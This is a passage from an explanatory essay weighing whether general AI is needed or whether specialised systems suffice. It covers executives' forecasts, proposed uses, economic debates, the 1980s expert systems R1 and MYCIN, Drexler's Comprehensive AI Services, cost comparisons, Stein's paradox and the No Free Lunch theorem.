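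Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’* reports that in November he told investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. In his 2024 essay, he had counted the years from the arrival of powerful AI and called his forecasts guesses. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which is a reason to discount his added confidence.

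Drug development is another reason for caution. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Hassabis believed computer simulation could make drug discovery 1,000 times more efficient. At that point, the cancer drugs being developed by Isomorphic Labs, the Google spin-off he runs, were still in preclinical trials, the stage before tests on people. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that AI developers have to "stop talking in the hypothetical about curing cancer and actually cure cancer".

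### Five kinds of use

Developers and other advocates propose roughly five kinds of use for AGI. Most involve work that people and specialised AI could not do in practice because of limits on cost, speed or scale. None clearly involves work that would be impossible for them in principle, because people with unlimited time could probably do nearly everything proposed.

The simplest proposed use is *ordinary labour at large scale*, such as Altman's million junior engineers. A person could do the work of any one of them, so this use matters only on the practical reading. It would make possible work that nobody orders today because it costs too much, such as custom software for a charity with three staff. Ready-made software already covers common needs like scheduling volunteers' shifts, so virtual engineers would matter more for unusual needs. Whether they would be worth hiring depends on the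 price of AI labour compared with wages.

For *research*, Amodei's example is a "virtual biologist". Scientists already use chatbots to review literature, write and debug code, analyse data and plan experiments (OpenAI, 2026). The virtual biologist would go much further and do nearly everything biologists do, including designing experiments, running them through lab robots or human assistants, and inventing new ways to measure things.

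Amodei's forecast relies on his estimate that biologists make about one major discovery a year, often a technique for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in the field. He thinks they depend on ingenuity more than on money or lab time, because very few people make them and many came years later than they could have. For example, CRISPR, now a standard gene-editing tool, comes from the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes in general. He argues that more and better researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

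This also answers the practical reading, since people did make the discovery, and Amodei measures AI's progress by how long people would have taken without it. CRISPR is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because biologists in the 1980s knew of many odd features of bacteria, and only hindsight makes it obvious which one deserved their attention. A few scientists may also keep succeeding partly because success brings them money and talented students. Amodei allows for work that intelligence can't speed up, such as growing cells and repeating experiments, so he doubts that AI could fit a century of biology into one year. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, has the more modest hope of doing 25 years of science in five, according to *OpenAI exec envisions 25 years of science in 5* (Buntz, 2026).

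Some work has to be done faster than people can do it. If hackers break into a hospital's network at three in the morning and start locking its records, a good security analyst could work out how to stop them, but perhaps not until lunchtime, when it no longer helps. The example applies to the practical reading, because the in-principle reading allows people any amount of time, which makes no sense for a task like this. Speed alone doesn't require AGI, because banks already use specialised software to block suspicious card payments almost instantly. A general system would help when the attack is new and stopping it takes some understanding of the hospital, such as which machines must stay on to keep patients alive. Attackers can use fast general systems too, so the net benefit depends partly on who gets them first.

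Another proposed use is work in *places where people can't go or aren't wanted*. A radio signal takes between about three and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can steer a rover in real time. Rovers already use specialised software to drive around rocks by themselves, which is enough on a planned route. If a rover came across something nobody had planned for, such as a possible fossil on a crumbling slope, a general system could decide on the spot whether to go closer. People could in principle fly there and look, so this is another practical case. More ambitiously, Altman has speculated that people might begin colonising space in the 2030s, and Hassabis thinks that people will be using the resources of the solar system within 10 to 30 years if developers get the technology right. Danger also keeps people out of some places on Earth, such as a damaged nuclear reactor. The main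 obstacle there is a lack of robots that can climb over rubble, and most definitions of AGI leave out physical skills.

One proposed use is to analyse confidential data without any person seeing it. For example, a patient might want years of therapy notes checked for signs of a missed diagnosis without a stranger reading them. A person could do the work, but would have to read the notes. This use counts under the net-benefit reading because keeping people out is itself the improvement, but only if the company that runs the AI can't read the notes either. Sending them to a large general model in someone else's data centre may be less private than trusting one doctor who has a professional duty to keep them secret.

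The last kind is *skilled help for people who can't afford it*. Amodei suggests an AI that would get people everything the government owes them by law and help them follow confusing rules. It could help a woman who has just given up work to look after her disabled son and may qualify for several benefits with different forms, deadlines and income limits. A welfare lawyer could sort this out in an afternoon, but she can't pay for one, and few governments employ enough advisers for everyone in her position. This use therefore answers the practical reading of the question. Online calculators handle standard cases, but they may give her the wrong answer if her son spends every other week with his father and the form has no box for that. Two other uses of this kind are Altman's tutor for every student and medical care as good as the American president's, which Elon Musk claims AI could eventually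 give everyone, according to Financial Express.

Poor people lack more than expertise, however. Amodei notes that output per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and about $75,000 in the United States, and he expects corruption, weak institutions and distrust of effective treatments to limit how much AI can help. Specialised AI can also help the poor. In McDowell's transcript, Hassabis says big drug companies avoid neglected diseases because there is little money in them, and that AlphaFold let researchers working on these diseases skip the slow work of finding protein structures and start on the drugs.

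### Which use matters most

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all put scientific progress at or near the top of their lists. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue against this ranking in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), published by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. They accept that a system able to automate all research and development (R&D) would add at least a few percentage points to yearly economic growth, even if it were used for nothing else. But they argue that R&D would not be its most valuable use, because the same system could also do ordinary jobs.

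Erdil and Barnett's main evidence is a breakdown of past growth. Between 1988 and 2022, American labour productivity (output per hour of work) grew by about 1.9% a year. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 points of that to private R&D, and Erdil and Barnett estimate that public research added about as much. Together, these account for roughly 20% of the growth. About half of the growth came from giving each worker more equipment and buildings, and the rest from sources such as better management, learning on the job and the spread of know-how. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. They reason that anyone who wants to produce the most economic value should automate whatever the economy pays the most for.

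Erdil and Barnett doubt that research will be automated first. By their count, AI that could only reason would manage just six of the 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job, and they think that by the time AI could do all 14, it could do most other jobs too. Many people expect AI research to be the exception, because better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI systems that do research, and these would find still better algorithms. Erdil and Barnett reply that those systems would also need to experiment, and that a fixed stock of chips would probably soon limit how many experiments they could run.

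Critics on online forums object that growth figures measure the wrong thing. If AI cured cancer, the extra years of life would be worth far more to people than economic statistics would show. That seems right, so Erdil and Barnett could be correct about growth and Hassabis about which benefit people should want most.

Other critics point out that the historical figures describe research by humans, who can keep only a few things in mind at once, take nearly three decades to train and manage only a few hours of hard thinking a day. The figures may be a poor guide to research without those limits. Epoch AI's article gives a partial answer. Even if R&D caused all of the productivity growth that extra labour and equipment can't explain, 1% more spending on R&D would raise output by only about 0.3%, whereas 1% more labour would raise it by about 0.6%. But estimates like these come from fairly small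 changes, and nobody has data on an economy with a thousand times as many researchers, or workers of any kind.

Some critics still expect AI research to be among the first jobs that AI takes over. AI researchers are expensive, few regulations restrict their work, one brilliant idea can make up for many bad ones, and AI companies know the job well. A country could also gain a lot of power from faster research on chips, weapons or hacking, even if its economy grew little. Another critic thought Erdil and Barnett had misread the executives, who were describing how large the benefits could be, not how they would divide between research and other work. That defence fits Amodei better than Altman, who said the effect on science might surpass everything else.

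Barnett replied that technological progress depends on infrastructure, tools and ordinary labour as well as on R&D, so AI could transform technology mainly by automating work outside R&D. The claim is only that automating R&D alone would raise output much less than automating labour in general. That is easier to defend, but research could still be the use that matters most for health or national power.

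Erdil and Barnett also predicted that AI would take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it greatly sped up science. Mathematics is a partial exception. ETV Bharat reports that Altman said at the December conference that few people had expected AI to tackle the hardest problems in mathematics. But Erdil and Barnett had noted that proving theorems takes little besides reasoning, so success in mathematics is weak evidence about how AI will perform in laboratory science.

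The sceptic's case depends partly on this dispute. If most of the value lay in a few scientific problems, a few dozen systems like AlphaFold might capture much of it, provided the problems had the three features Hassabis looks for. If the value is spread across thousands of different jobs, as Erdil and Barnett think, somebody would have to build thousands of specialised systems, which strengthens the case for one general worker.

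### Whether reaching AGI would change much

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, think people expect too much of AGI itself. In a 2025 essay they argue that a company's announcement that it had built AGI, by whatever definition, would have no implications for businesses or governments. They think no particular level of ability marks AGI's arrival, and they expect any large economic effects to take decades. AI companies treat AGI as a milestone like the first working atomic bomb, but the bomb's builders could see at once that they had succeeded, and its effects were immediate.

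To show why, they imagine a much more competent version of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025 that could search the web and use other software as it reasoned. It would always find the right page and could download and run any program it needed. If asked to play chess, for example, it would download a chess program and beat any human. They think it would arguably be AGI, but expect it to fail badly at many real-world tasks. It also couldn't learn new skills from experience without further training.

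They see adoption as the main obstacle. Before AI can raise a country's output, companies have to build useful products with it, workers have to learn to use them, organisations have to change how they work, and governments have to write suitable laws. Electricity, computers and the internet all took decades to spread. Even in the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged less than 3% a year, and was remarkable because it lasted for decades. Workers also move to other tasks as machines make some tasks cheap, so a system that could do most of today's valuable work might not be able to do most of the valuable work 20 years later.

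If adoption is the slow part, many organisations would gain more over the next few years from learning to use the AI they already have than from getting a better model. This gives the sceptic some support, but it doesn't make AGI useless, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that it does.

Slow adoption delays some uses of AGI more than others. Amodei agrees that many technologies spread slowly, but makes an exception for medicine, because people generally use a drug once it exists. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. AlphaFold spread quickly too, because looking up a protein is free and easy.

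Ordinary labour is a harder case, because a company can't use a million virtual engineers until it has decided what they should build, given them access to its systems and worked out who is responsible for their mistakes. Erdil and Barnett consider ordinary labour the most valuable use, but they too expect AI to take over jobs gradually, across several years or even decades, so their timeline is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than it first appears.

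The best reason to expect faster adoption of AGI is that it could help with its own installation, which earlier technologies couldn't do. Factory owners had to work out how to rearrange their buildings around electric motors, whereas a capable general system could write the software, train the staff and draft the procedures. People would still have to approve the changes, and in hospitals, courts and schools that could take years.

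## What expert systems could and could not cover

The sufficiency argument depends on engineers being able to build a specialised system for any task that matters. Companies tested this in the 1980s by building hundreds of expert systems. Two of the best documented are R1, which worked out how to assemble computers, and MYCIN, the Stanford program that recommended antibiotics. Both did about as well as specialists at their tasks, but only R1 went into regular use.

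### One rule at work

In the late 1970s Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose a computer's parts individually, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Someone had to check each order for missing parts and decide where each part went. DEC had already tried three times to automate the job with ordinary programs. In December 1978 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University started a fourth attempt, R1, which DEC later called XCON.

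McDermott (1980) traces how the program R1 handled one order for a VAX-11/780, a computer that filled several cabinets. The order had 142 components, including memory, disk drives, tape drives, terminals and a printer. R1 looked up each one in a database that held about eight facts per component, such as its voltage, and copied the relevant facts into a *working memory*, a list of everything it had established about the order so far.

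R1 stored its rules separately, each with some conditions and an action. It compared the rules with its working memory, chose one whose conditions all held, and carried out its action. When one matching rule was a special case of another, R1 chose the special case. Each action changed the working memory, so different rules applied, and R1 repeated the process.

At step 248, R1 began assigning power supplies to the order's two unibus adaptors, which connect the processor to devices such as printers. One of the rules for this stage had these conditions:

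- R1 is currently assigning power supplies.
- A unibus adaptor is in a cabinet, in a known position.
- The cabinet has room for that adaptor's power supply.
- A power supply is available.
- No H7101 regulator is available.

If all five conditions held, R1 added an H7101 regulator to the order. The customer's package included only one H7101, but two adaptors needed two. Once R1 had used the first regulator, the rule applied and R1 added another. This met the conditions of a neighbouring rule, so R1 put the power supply and the regulator in the cabinet. The final parts list shows one H7101 under "components added".

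R1 took about 1,250 steps to finish the order. It left out two disk drives because the only suitable controller already had its maximum of eight, and added a note that the customer might have forgotten to order a second controller. Then it printed cabinet diagrams, a floor plan and a list of cables for the technicians. R1 needed only the rule, and nothing in the program explained what a regulator does or why an adaptor needs one.

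### What R1 achieved

Building the first version of R1 that DEC could use took less than one person-year, according to McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981). In late 1979 six experts checked its work on 50 real orders, usually spending an hour or more on each. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and DEC began using R1 in a factory in January 1980.

The next few months went worse. Between May and December, staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders, although DEC had expected R1 to get at least 90% right. Some reports were false alarms, and others came from errors in the database or in the order itself. But R1 had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders, and new ones kept exposing gaps in its rules.

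DEC almost cancelled R1, its program for configuring computer orders, three times, according to Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*. By 1986 DEC had put over 50 person-years into R1, which had grown from about 750 rules to about 3,500. Roughly a third of the new rules covered more types of computer, and about 15% gave R1 extra tasks such as planning the floor layout. R1 configured more than 97% of orders for VAX-11 computers. Orders went through faster and with fewer errors, which mattered to DEC because customers paid only once their machines worked.

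This is good evidence for the sceptic. The task was too complicated for ordinary programming, people did it slowly and made mistakes, and a narrow system took over nearly all of it. But the 97% figure applies only to orders for one family of computers, and it came after seven years of work on a task that suited the method. McDermott thinks the project would probably have failed if it had begun with DEC's older PDP-11 computers, which had more than ten times as many possible components.

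### Why doctors never used MYCIN

MYCIN had to give advice in a field where experts often disagree. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested it on ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each prescribed a treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a program.

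The raters found MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65% of the time. The five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5%, ranging from 42.5% to 62.5%. The patients' own doctors scored 57.5% and the student 30%. MYCIN never failed to treat a treatable infection, while the student failed to in three cases.

MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, on just ten cases, so the result shows that it prescribed about as well as a specialist but not that it was better. Everyone also worked from a summary of the history, examination and laboratory results that somebody else had prepared. The test therefore covered the choice of treatment but not the work of finding out what was wrong with the patient.

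MYCIN's developers never tried it on the wards. In *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, they explain that doctors would have rejected it for mundane reasons. A doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a long series of questions, often by retyping laboratory results already on another Stanford computer. A session could take 30 minutes to an hour. Most doctors were also satisfied with how they chose antibiotics, even though the developers had evidence that they often chose badly. In addition, two of the project's medical experts were leaving Stanford, and money to extend the rules was hard to find.

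The group's next program, ONCOCIN, helped doctors follow chemotherapy plans, and a Stanford clinic began using it in 1981. It took five to seven minutes to use and replaced a form that doctors had to fill in by hand. Doctors could change its recommendations. Its rules were also easier to collect, because the clinic's treatment plans were already in writing.

A general system might have got MYCIN into use by reading the patient's records itself, but so might an ordinary connection to the laboratory's computer, which the developers considered and couldn't afford. MYCIN's history is better evidence that a system can do its central task well and still not be useful unless someone or something also does the small, easily overlooked tasks around it.

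### Three limits of written rules

The first difficulty was getting the rules out of the experts. DEC's configurers could easily tell McDermott the main stages of their job and their usual order. He then asked what they did at each stage and pressed them for exceptions until they assured him he had everything. When R1 started on real orders, the experts looked at the results and asked how it could have done such a thing. The conditions it had missed usually seemed obvious to them once they saw the mistake. R1 ended up needing twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task.

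This is a mild case of *Polanyi's paradox*, named after Michael Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell. In the extreme case, nobody can put the knowledge into words. For example, people recognise a friend's face at once but can't give a rule that would let a stranger recognise it. The configurers could state their rules, but only when a mistake reminded them. McDermott suspected that the way they stored their knowledge made it hard to recall the conditions for an action from the action alone.

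An expert system can cover knowledge of that kind if its builders can tolerate frequent mistakes. DEC could, because its staff checked R1's diagrams before anyone assembled a computer. A hospital can't let a program make mistakes on current patients, but MYCIN's developers could use hundreds of old cases instead.

It also took many orders for most of the exceptions to come up. McDermott counted which rules R1 used on 20 sample orders, leaving aside the rules that only printed the results. About a third applied to every order, and about a third applied to none. He expected that 200 orders would have used nearly all the rules, but a new order could still need a rule nobody had written.

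The second limit is that rules work only in the situations their writers had in mind. MYCIN had a list of 120 organisms to choose from and, as Bobrow and colleagues point out, no model of how diseases cause symptoms. If a patient's headache came from something other than an infection, MYCIN could not work that out. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, MYCIN's developers recommend using such systems for narrow problems with a fixed list of possible answers and a limited vocabulary, which they call a "closed world".

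Even in its own field, R1 depended on people to notice that it was solving the wrong problem. In July 1980 a factory manager complained that it added missing parts to incomplete orders. DEC had wanted R1 partly to do this, and about one order in five was incomplete. But the factory built what it could and asked the customer about the rest, so R1's diagrams for those orders were useless there. McDermott and two DEC engineers fixed this in less than a month of work by having R1 configure such orders twice, the second time without the parts that couldn't yet be connected.

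Some researchers tried to make expert systems less brittle by giving them deeper knowledge. The program Sophie, for instance, could reason from basic principles about how a device works and use the same knowledge to predict its behaviour and find its faults. In 1986, Bobrow and colleagues judged such systems too slow for anything but research. Other researchers built systems that covered more subject matter. Caduceus, which *Knowledge Discovery from Medical Data and Development of an Expert System* describes as an attempt to improve on MYCIN, covered internal medicine and could eventually diagnose up to 1,000 diseases. It was much broader than MYCIN but still far from general, since its medical knowledge would not help it with an unrelated task such as configuring a computer.

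The third limit is upkeep. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that XCON had reached 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year. That is about a dozen rules every working day. XCON still performed well, but it was getting harder to change, and DEC designed a new programming language for its successor.

The changes came mainly from the products. When DEC brought out a new disk drive, XCON couldn't configure an order for it until someone had written rules for it. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (1993), report that DEC's product knowledge became too complex for one person to maintain, so the staff split the rules into modules and specialised. MYCIN's developers stopped updating it in 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had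 made its advice badly out of date.

### A rough sum

How much work would it take to build an expert system for everything that people do in their jobs? O\*NET, a database run by the US Department of Labor, lists the tasks in each occupation. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, count 18,796 tasks across 1,016 occupations. (The newest edition of O\*NET's *Task Statements* has 18,838, which makes no real difference.) If every task needed as much work as R1 did by 1986, the total would be:

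18,796 tasks × 50 person-years = 939,800 person-years

That is about 94,000 people working for ten years. The United States alone employs more than a million software developers, so a rich country could do it if it wanted to. Keeping the systems up to date would be harder. In 1980 DEC set up a group of 12 people to maintain and extend R1 and bring it into use across the company. A group of that size for every task would take about 226,000 people, working indefinitely.

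These figures are rough and could be too high or too low. R1's first usable version took under one person-year, and at that rate the total would be less than 19,000 person-years. But an O\*NET task can be much broader than what R1 did. Li and colleagues count 73,308 smaller activities within the same tasks, which would take about 3.7 million person-years at 50 person-years each.

Engineers can also reuse their work. Wright and colleagues built one platform at the telephone company AT&T and used it to configure several products, so the second product cost less than the first. Many tasks don't need an expert system, either because ordinary software already does them or because, like washing dishes, they are mostly manual.

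The sum is too generous in one respect, because it treats R1's success as typical. R1's builders chose a task with clear steps and a checkable result. For a task such as comforting a frightened child, more person-years of work may not help, because nobody knows what rules to write.

### How a sceptic can answer

A sceptic can reply that nobody proposed to cover all 18,796 tasks with software. The sufficiency argument needs machines to do the tasks that suit them and people to do the rest. DEC divided the work this way. R1 took over the repetitive orders, so the technical editors who had done the job before could spend their time on the interesting ones. Bobrow and colleagues report that the editors produced more and liked the work better. Xerox planned for this division from the start with Pride, a program that helped engineers design the paper path in copiers. Its builders expected that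 some design knowledge would always be missing, so they had the program prompt the engineer for guidance when it got stuck.

Not every expert system needed 50 person-years. In the late 1980s Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported that the chemical company Du Pont had 200 in use and expected to have 2,000 by 1990. The head of its AI programme put this down to falling costs, since even sophisticated systems could now run on personal computers. The 2,000 was a forecast by the man running the programme, but 200 working systems is already a lot for one company. If small systems like these can handle the common cases in many jobs, people may be able to handle the rest, though the amount of work done would then depend on what those people cost.

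The sceptic can also point to *machine learning*, in which engineers give a program many examples and let it find the patterns itself, so nobody has to write most of the rules. This gets around even the extreme form of Polanyi's paradox. People can't say how they recognise a face, but they can label thousands of photographs with the right names, and a program can learn from those. AlphaFold also learned from examples. The sum above is therefore an outdated estimate of what specialised systems would cost to build now.

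Machine learning needs examples rather than rules, however, and some tasks have few examples. Li and colleagues find that good accuracy can be fairly cheap but near-perfect accuracy costs far more, so the cheapest arrangement is often for AI to do part of a task and a person to do the rest. This supports the sceptic's division of labour, at least on cost.

Li and colleagues also point out that companies increasingly start from a general-purpose model that someone else has trained, which spreads the cost of training over many tasks. General models can now also write software, including rules of the kind that R1 used. Both developments make specialised systems much cheaper to build, but both depend on general models.

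### Where rules are still the better choice

Rule-based programs remain the usual choice for calculating tax and payroll, checking whether someone qualifies for a benefit, configuring products with many options and preventing trains from being sent onto conflicting routes. In most of these cases somebody has already written the rules down. A tax program's developers don't have to interview experts to find the exceptions, because the government publishes them with the law. The rules still change, but the government announces the changes, so the upkeep is easier to plan than XCON's was.

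These are also jobs where people want the same answer every time and need to know where it came from. If a payroll program deducts too much from someone's wages, an accountant can find the rule responsible and correct it for everybody. A learned model may have no single rule to find, and retraining it to fix one error can cause others. Engineers can check a railway's rules against every dangerous combination of signals and points before any train runs, but nobody can do an equivalent check on a large language model.

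The same concern came up in medicine. In a 1980 survey by MYCIN's developers, doctors rated the ability to explain its reasoning as the most important requirement for a program that gives medical advice. A rule-based program can do this fairly easily by listing the rules it used, but the explanation can be shallow. MYCIN could show which findings led to its diagnosis, but not how the disease had caused them.

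Rules and learning can be combined. Someone filing taxes could have a general model read their receipts and pick out the business expenses, then have an ordinary tax program calculate the bill. The program would do the arithmetic correctly, but the bill would still be wrong if the model had classed a family holiday as business travel.

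## One general model or many specialised ones

In the 1980s, companies had to build each expert system mostly from scratch, so covering many tasks was expensive. Today a developer can start from one general model and adapt it, or use it to direct a group of specialised programs. If a large enough collection of specialised systems could do everything a general system could, nobody would need to build the general one. Whether such a collection is a realistic alternative depends on what each approach costs and how well it performs.

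### General ability without a general agent

The engineer Eric Drexler developed the idea of such a collection at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he calls it Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). He starts from what people want AI to do for them, such as translating a letter or designing an aircraft wing, and calls each of these a service. Many earlier writers on advanced AI had instead pictured a single artificial mind that pursues its own goals and keeps rewriting itself. In CAIS, no service needs every skill, because general ability belongs to the whole collection, which becomes more general as developers add to it.

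The most important service in the collection is making new services. Suppose a fish farm wants software that can spot sick salmon in underwater video, and nobody sells any. One service would interpret the request and ask the farmer which signs of illness matter. Others would propose a design, train a detector on video of healthy and sick fish, and test it. Once the detector was running on the farm, others would monitor it and upgrade it when a new disease appeared. The farmer would have a program that only spots sick salmon, and the development services could then serve other customers. AI research also consists of tasks like these, so the collection could speed up its own improvement without any one system modifying itself.

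A service can use a great deal of knowledge to do a narrow task. Drexler's example is translation, which improves with knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry. But the program only turns one text into another, and its task ends when the translation is done.

Drexler prefers specialised services mainly because they are easier to control. Engineers can test each one separately, have rival systems check each other's work, and sell products that don't change after testing. He admits that advanced services would also make it easier to build a dangerous general agent, and he expects someone to build one unless others actively prevent it.

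Drexler also argues that AGI agents offer "no compelling value", but this is close to true by definition. He says the "C" in CAIS is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI, so anyone who thinks an AGI agent could provide a service that the collection couldn't has either misunderstood the model or thinks the collection can't be built. So the real dispute is whether developers can build the collection, and at what cost.

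Drexler's model also gives the sceptic less support than it seems to. The sufficiency argument relies on specialised tools plus people, but Drexler's full collection of tools could do, or learn to do, nearly all cognitive work, including inventing new tools. Under many definitions, that collection would be AGI. Drexler argues against putting all of that ability into one self-modifying agent.

### What a shared model saves

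Drexler's report came out in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's first paper on its language model GPT-2. In June 2023 Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote Epoch AI's article on broad automation, argued that the report had missed the importance of general-purpose models. He read Drexler as describing a world where developers train a new model from scratch for each task, though he acknowledged that Drexler may not have meant this. Training from scratch was reasonable when it took little computation, but it is very wasteful when a model needs something like 10^25 arithmetic operations to perform well.

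Barnett illustrated this with invented figures. Suppose building a system for any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion. A company could instead spend $999 billion on a general model and then $1 billion adapting it to each task.

| Number of tasks | Separate systems | General model, then adapted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2 | $2 trillion | $1.001 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
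| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

The general condition is easy to work out. Let *G* be the cost of the general model, *A* the cost of adapting it to one task, *S* the cost of building a separate system for one task, and *n* the number of tasks. The general model is cheaper overall when

*G* + *nA* < *nS*, which means *n* > *G* / (*S* − *A*).

This assumes that *S* is bigger than *A*, because if adapting the general model to a task costs as much as building a separate system, the general model never pays for itself. In Barnett's example, *G* / (*S* − *A*) is 999 / 999, or 1, so the general model is cheaper from the second task onwards.

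His figures favour the general model because they assume that each separate system takes as many resources to build as a general model and its first adaptation together. AlphaFold took far fewer. Aguirre estimates that it used about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4. If every separate system used that little, and adapting a general model used none, the general model would have to cover more than 100,000 tasks to use less computation than the separate systems combined. O\*NET lists fewer than 19,000 tasks for all the occupations it covers. If separate systems needed ten times as much computation as AlphaFold, however, the threshold would fall to 10,000 tasks, and a general model that covered all the O\*NET tasks would use less.

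AlphaFold is probably a poor guide to the cost of most tasks, because it had a fixed question and an archive of measured structures. A program that handles complaints for an electricity company has to understand ordinary language, moving house, broken meters and people who are upset. A program for a housing charity would need much of the same knowledge, and it makes little sense to pay for it twice. Barnett's argument is therefore stronger for office work than for scientific problems that come with their own data.

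Barnett also concluded from his example that many tasks could be automated at around the same time, because once the expensive general model exists, automating each further task costs little. He accepted that the change might not be very sudden, since each version of GPT was only somewhat more general than the last. He expected only a few companies to be able to afford the best general models, and he warned that a flaw in one of them could carry over to every product built on it. The formula leaves out that risk, which adds to the security case for specialised systems.

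In 2023, Drexler looked back on his report and accepted part of this criticism. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, and had not foreseen that one model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. But he thought the services picture still described the industry fairly well, because companies use extra training and instructions to give general models focused jobs. In his view, general ability makes specialisation easier. He still knew of no persuasive argument for putting everything into one powerful agent.

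### What it costs to run them

Besides the cost of building it, a large general model costs more than a smaller one each time someone uses it. Barnett gave this higher cost of use as the main reason to expect specialised models to survive. He thought a chief executive's job might need all the generality available, while a much smaller model could translate acceptably.

Suppose a general model costs *r* more per use than a small specialised one. For a task that comes up *m* times, building the specialised model pays when

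*m* × *r* > *S* − *A*.

If the specialised model costs $1 million more to build than an adaptation of the general one, and saves one cent per use, it pays for itself after 100 million uses. A spam filter at a large email company could reach that number within a day, but a tool for planning one village's flood defences never would. So specialised models make more financial sense for very common tasks, and general ones for the many tasks that each come up rarely.

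Belova and colleagues put the most weight on running costs. They argue that answering questions now uses more energy than training, especially with reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they reply. They favour models with about 3 to 32 billion parameters, some small enough to run on a phone. Medical questions could then stay on the phone, and the model's owner would not need a data centre to answer them.

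A developer can start with a general model and specialise it later. Michaud and colleagues found that cutting down a general model took less data than training a small one from scratch, and Barnett also expected companies to compress general models after adapting them. The resulting model is cheap to run, but somebody still has to pay for the general model first. *How and why to read Drexler on AI* describes the view in Drexler's later writing that properly coordinated groups of small models can outcompete large ones on narrow tasks.

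### Stein's paradox and the case for pooling

Cost aside, a general model might perform better because it learns from more kinds of data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues favour specialisation, but they take this possibility seriously because of Stein's paradox, a result in statistics.

Suppose someone measures ten unrelated quantities once each, such as the errors of ten clocks made by different companies. Each measurement has random noise with a variance of 1. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its measurement. Each estimate has an expected squared error of 1, so the total for all ten is 10.

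In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein published a formula that always does better in total, as long as there are at least three quantities. If there are *p* quantities and the measurements are *x*₁ to *x*ₚ, the James–Stein estimate of quantity *i* is

(1 − (*p* − 2) / (*x*₁² + … + *x*ₚ²)) × *x*ᵢ.

If the squares of ten measurements add up to 20, the part in brackets is 1 − 8/20, or 0.6, so every estimate is 60% of its measurement. In effect, the formula uses all ten measurements to estimate what proportion of each one is probably noise, and shrinks them all towards zero by that proportion.

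The expected total error is

*p* − (*p* − 2)² × E[1 / (*x*₁² + … + *x*ₚ²)],

where E stands for the average over the random noise. The subtracted term is always positive, so the total is below *p* whatever the true values are. The gain is biggest at the origin, where all the true values are zero. The average in the formula is then 1 / (*p* − 2), so the total error is *p* − (*p* − 2), which is 2. With ten quantities, that is 2 instead of 10. The gain shrinks as the true values move away from zero, but it never quite disappears. Zero isn't special either, since a statistician can choose any other point in advance and pull the estimates towards that.

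El-Mhamdi and colleagues explain that statisticians therefore call it *inadmissible* to learn from three or more sets of data separately, meaning that some other method is never worse on average and is sometimes better. They suggest that the same principle may help explain why language models improve with more data of every kind. A more familiar example is a film recommendation service, which makes better suggestions to one customer by learning from others with similar tastes.

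But Stein's result concerns the total error, and an individual estimate can get worse. Suppose nine of the ten clocks are exactly right and the tenth is four minutes fast. The James–Stein formula cuts the total expected error from 10 to about 7, mostly by improving the estimates for the nine good clocks. The expected error for the tenth clock rises from 1 to almost 3, because the formula pulls an unusual value towards the others. Similarly, a company that wants AI for thousands of tasks may do best with a general model, while a laboratory that cares about a single unusual task may do better with its own.

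The theorem also leaves out the cost and security problems of pooled data, and it is about estimating numbers, so it proves nothing about a neural network that learns both law and biology. The practical case for pooling is that legal and medical documents use the same grammar and describe the same world, so a model trained on both learns things useful for each.

### Why the No Free Lunch theorem says little

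Goldfeder and colleagues argue from the No Free Lunch theorem that truly general AI is not feasible and that an algorithm outperforms others by fitting its target problem. The theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for optimisation in 1997, holds that no method beats any other when the results are averaged over every possible problem.

A small example shows why a theorem of this kind is true. There are 16 possible rules that give the answer yes or no for each of four inputs. A learner sees one rule's answers for three of the inputs and has to predict the fourth. Whatever those three answers are, exactly two rules fit them, and one gives yes for the fourth input while the other gives no. Averaged over all 16 rules, every learner is therefore right half the time, whether it follows the pattern in the answers it has seen or predicts against it.

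The problem with the average is that it gives equal weight to every possible rule, and nearly all possible rules have no pattern. If a patient's record consists of 20 yes-or-no facts, there are about a million possible records. Most rules for labelling those records "ill" or "healthy" look like a million coin tosses, with no connection between the labels of almost identical patients. Real patients with similar records tend to have similar illnesses, so a learner that assumes this will do well in medicine. The assumption will hurt it only on strange problems that nobody has to solve.

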